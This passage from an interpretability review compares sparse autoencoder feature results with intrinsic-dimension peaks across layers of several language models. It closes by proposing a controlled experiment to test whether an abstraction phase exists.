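The best SAE evidence for a shift to meaning comes from comparing languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, studied 15 languages in Llama-3.2-1B. Features active in at least nine of the languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while features specific to one language were mostly in the middle to late layers. They see this as support for the view that the model turns words into a language-independent representation, processes it, and then translates the result back into words.

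The order fits an abstraction phase, but the method is poorly suited to showing which layers the phase occupies. It includes only features that are active on more than 10% of the tokens in at least one language. Features that common are more likely to track something general, such as punctuation or position in a sentence, than the content of a particular sentence. The dictionaries are also applied to the MLP outputs instead of the hidden states, so they show when a layer adds information but not how long that information stays. Andrylie and colleagues give no boundary layer.

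*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, compares texts that express the same idea in different forms, such as Python code and pseudocode. Individual features that specialised in one kind of text overlapped little between forms of the same topic. But when the author compared all active features together, texts clustered by topic, at every layer tested in GPT-2 small and only at the last layer tested in Gemma-2-9B. The lowest layers tested were layer 6 of 12 and layer 23 of 42, so the result cannot show where an early change occurs in either model. It does show that conclusions about form and meaning can depend on whether one compares single features or whole patterns of activation.

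Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained SAEs on the last-token representations of exam questions at selected layers of Pythia-12B and applied each SAE to the other layers. Features from the SAEs trained at layers 0 and 2 were active in the early layers, declined in the middle and partly returned near the output. Features from those trained at layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their training layers. Hidden states drift into new directions with depth, so a feature's low activity far from its training layer does not show that the information is missing there. Each SAE also allowed only one of its 512 features to be active at a time, so it works more like a method for grouping questions than an ordinary SAE.

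Sawmya and colleagues also mapped the cosine similarity between layers and identified three blocks: layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35 and layer 36. They chose the borders by looking at the map, and cosine similarity can depend heavily on a few coordinates. Still, the border after layer 3 is at a similar depth to the break between feature directions in the smaller models.

### The dates side by side

The table lists these results alongside the dimension landmarks. Relative depth is based on the number of layers that have processed the hidden state, if the source makes that number clear. Otherwise it is based on the published layer number, which could be off by one.

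| Study | Model | What happens | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* | GPT-2 small | Most features lose their match by direction | 0.08 |
| Same | Gemma-2-2B | Most features lose their match by direction | 0.08 |
| Sawmya and colleagues | Pythia-12B | Similarity between layers drops (no SAE) | 0.08 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Four models with 32 layers | Dimension peak starts | 0.19–0.22 |
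| Liu and Deng | Llama-3.1-8B | Output-token features overtake input-token features | 0.34 |
| *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* | Pythia-6.9B | Dimension is highest | 0.41 |
| Doimo and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Dimension is highest, on exam questions | 0.50 |
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | Dimension peak starts | 0.53 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Four models with 32 layers | Dimension peak ends | 0.63 |
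| Cheng and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | Dimension peak ends | 0.72 |
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Feature turnover is highest | Later layers |
| *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* | Gemma-2-9B | Topic clusters appear, among four layers tested | Last layer |

The three values of 0.08 come from the first, second and third layers of networks with 12, 26 and 36 layers. A 12-layer network cannot have a break earlier than 0.08. The agreement could just mean that a lot changes in the first few layers of any model. Sakajo and colleagues' early border in Llama-3.1-8B, after layer 3, would also fit this explanation. In a 32-layer model, the dimension peak usually starts three or four layers after that border.

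Whether the SAE timing matches the dimension profile depends largely on which part of the profile we compare it with. The break between feature directions comes before the peak, so it is closest to the onset. Liu and Deng's crossing lies between the onset and the maximum. The high turnover in late layers fits the end of the peak or the layers after it. The peak is so wide that a match with some part of the profile is hard to avoid. In Llama-3-8B, about 19 of the 32 layers lie inside the peak or within two layers of its edges.

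### Comparisons within one model

The timing does not match in GPT-2 small, where the break between feature directions comes at the first step between layers, well before estimated dimension reaches its maximum. Mabrok found that dimension rises from layer 0 to a maximum in the middle layers and, with the maximum-likelihood estimator, then falls from 23.1 to 11.2 at the output. In two other 12-layer models, OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, dimension is highest at layers 9 and 4 respectively, so a maximum right after the first layer would be unusual. The break could still coincide with the start of the rise, but Mabrok does not use a stated rule to identify where the rise starts.

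Both methods use tokens from all positions, which helps the comparison, but Mabrok's samples are small, while the SAEs learned from far more text. The dictionaries do not reproduce the hump either. In GPT-2 small, the estimated dimension of the set of feature directions, excluding single-token features, is 118 at layer 0, 398 in the middle and 422 at the last layer. It rises at first, as the dimension of the hidden states does, but does not fall afterward. Feature directions and hidden states are different point clouds, so their dimensions need not agree, but the SAE results do not confirm the peak here.

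The evidence from Gemma 2 is mixed. Baroni and colleagues found a dimension peak in Gemma-2-9B using last tokens of ordinary text, and Liu and Deng found that token-related features are least common in the middle of the same model. Both results distinguish the middle layers from the first and last ones. But if the model already represented meaning at the peak, we might expect texts on the same topic to cluster by layer 23, and the LessWrong post reports such clusters only at layer 41. The post's clustering measures may miss weaker structure because its Gemma features are so widely shared between texts. It is also an informal study, and its author claims only moderate confidence.

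The match is closest for Llama 3. The crossing at layer 11 falls inside the dimension peak of Llama-3-8B, but it comes four or five layers after the onset and five before the maximum that Doimo and colleagues found on exam questions. If the relevant event were instead the fall in input-token features, its midpoint would come before the crossing and might be closer to the onset, but Liu and Deng do not report the layer where it occurs. The comparison also mixes Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and compares a measure that uses no text with one based on last tokens.

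The SAE results and the dimension profile therefore agree on the rough order of the changes but not on the layers where they happen. Features in early layers relate more to the current token, features in late layers relate more to the next one, and the middle layers have fewer features of either kind. We would expect this order if there were an abstraction phase, but also if the model shifted gradually from processing the input to predicting the next token.

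### Would agreement be independent evidence?

Even exact agreement could arise simply because both methods start from the same hidden states. Suppose a hidden state is a sum of $k$ active features, and its neighbours have the same features active at independently varying strengths. The neighbours then lie in a flat region with $k$ dimensions, so a neighbour-based estimate should be close to $k$. If the model starts combining 15 features instead of 10, an SAE and GRIDE would both detect the same increase in the number of active features.

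In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) used sparse coding, a forerunner of today's SAEs, to estimate how many features make up each hidden state in four small BERT models. The number was lowest in the first and last layers and higher in between, much like a hump in intrinsic dimension. They suggest that the model detects more high-level features in the middle layers and then keeps only those needed for its prediction. The result supports the shape of the profile, but it doesn't show that the extra features represent meaning. The link between feature count and dimension is also looser in practice than in the simple example, because large dictionaries often have 80 or more features active at once, while dimension estimates for the same kind of model are in the tens.

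Growing vectors can also change an SAE's results by themselves. Many SAEs minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. For perpendicular features, the SAE can treat each one separately. If a feature is present with strength $a$, the SAE chooses the $z \geq 0$ that minimises

$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is $z = a - \lambda/2$ if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 2$ and features of strength 3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, only one feature is active. Doubling the hidden state doubles the strengths to 6, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.4, and three features become active. The model has added no information, and the dimension estimate stays the same. In real models the vectors also lengthen in the layers where dimension rises, so growth alone could produce a change in an SAE at about that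 depth. An SAE that always keeps a fixed number of features avoids this particular problem.

The identity of the last token could also affect both methods. SAEs devote many features to common tokens, so if texts with the same last word cluster less tightly in the late layers, token features could lose their matches at the same time as the dimension profile changes shape. A few dominant directions could also affect both methods, because SAEs can devote features to them and they can change which texts are neighbours.

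The dimension peak is absent in untrained models, but SAE features often look interpretable even in the randomised models that Heap and colleagues studied. An interpretable feature at layer 7 is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything there. Single-token features declined with depth only in trained models, so the timing of that decline would be a better quantity to compare with the peak. The break between feature directions still needs to be checked in a random model, since a random network also accumulates updates on top of its input.

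Agreement would be more convincing if the layer where the dimension peak starts and the layer where SAE features stop depending on wording shifted together from model to model. OPT-6.7B would be a good test because its dimension peak starts about ten layers later than Pythia-6.9B's, although both models have 32 layers and hidden states of the same length. If SAE features also stopped depending on wording ten layers later in OPT, a general effect of depth could not explain the match. None of the SAE studies discussed here includes OPT.

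### A test that could settle it

A decisive comparison would apply SAEs and GRIDE to the last tokens of the same texts, in OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B and several other models. Training an SAE requires far more than 10,000 examples, so researchers would train it on all tokens from a large corpus except the first token of each text. The test texts should all end in the same word, so that differences between final tokens cannot produce the result.

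The researchers would also need an SAE measure of meaning that does not depend on whether someone can name a feature. They could use pairs of paraphrases, and pairs of texts with nearly the same words but different content, such as sentences with the subject and object swapped. At each layer, they would count the active features that paraphrases share and subtract the number shared by the other pairs. The score should rise where meaning starts to matter more than wording.

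Both curves need the same dating rule, fixed before anyone sees the results. Let $y_{\min}$ be the lowest value before the curve's maximum, and $y_{\max}$ the maximum. The date could be the first layer after the minimum at which

$$y(\ell) \geq y_{\min} + 0.5\,(y_{\max} - y_{\min})$$

Unlike Cheng and colleagues' rule for the onset of the peak, this measure does not depend on how the curve falls after the peak. The width of the rise, counted in layers from 20% to 80% of its height, would show how abrupt the change is. A linear rise over ten layers has a width of six, while an abrupt switch should have a width of one or two.

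The SAEs should come in several sizes, with at least five random starts for each. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, that even the training data does not fix which features an SAE finds. If the date changed with the size or the random start by more than a few layers, it would be a property of the dictionary. The researchers would then repeat everything under these conditions:

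- **Shuffled text**, where the rise in shared content should disappear along with most of the dimension peak.
- **Untrained models**, where any date that survives must come from the architecture or the method.
- **Norm-matched hidden states**, scaled to the same average length at every layer before SAE training. A second version would also remove the strongest direction.
- **Gaussian clouds** matched to the real hidden states, to see whether linear spread alone reproduces the dimension profile.

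The comparison also needs to account for chance agreement. Two estimates placed at random in a 32-layer network would fall within two layers of each other 15% of the time. Real estimates cluster in the first half of most networks, so a fairer baseline would pair each model's intrinsic-dimension estimate with the SAE estimates from other models. Estimates from the same model should match clearly better than these mixed pairs.

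| Outcome | Reading it would favour |
|---|---|
| The content score rises with dimension, within a few layers, and ten layers later in OPT than in Pythia; the match survives norm matching but not shuffling or the lack of training | A distinct abstraction phase at the dimension peak |
| The content score rises mainly where dimension falls | Meaning gathers after the peak |
| Gaussian clouds reproduce the dimension profile, and the content score follows a different course | The peak reflects linear spread, not abstraction |
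| Both curves move together across models but rise over ten or more layers | A link between dimension and meaning, without an abrupt phase |
| The SAE date stays in the first few layers of every model, trained or not | An effect of accumulating updates |
| The SAE date changes with dictionary size or random start | No reading, because the SAE does not supply a usable date |
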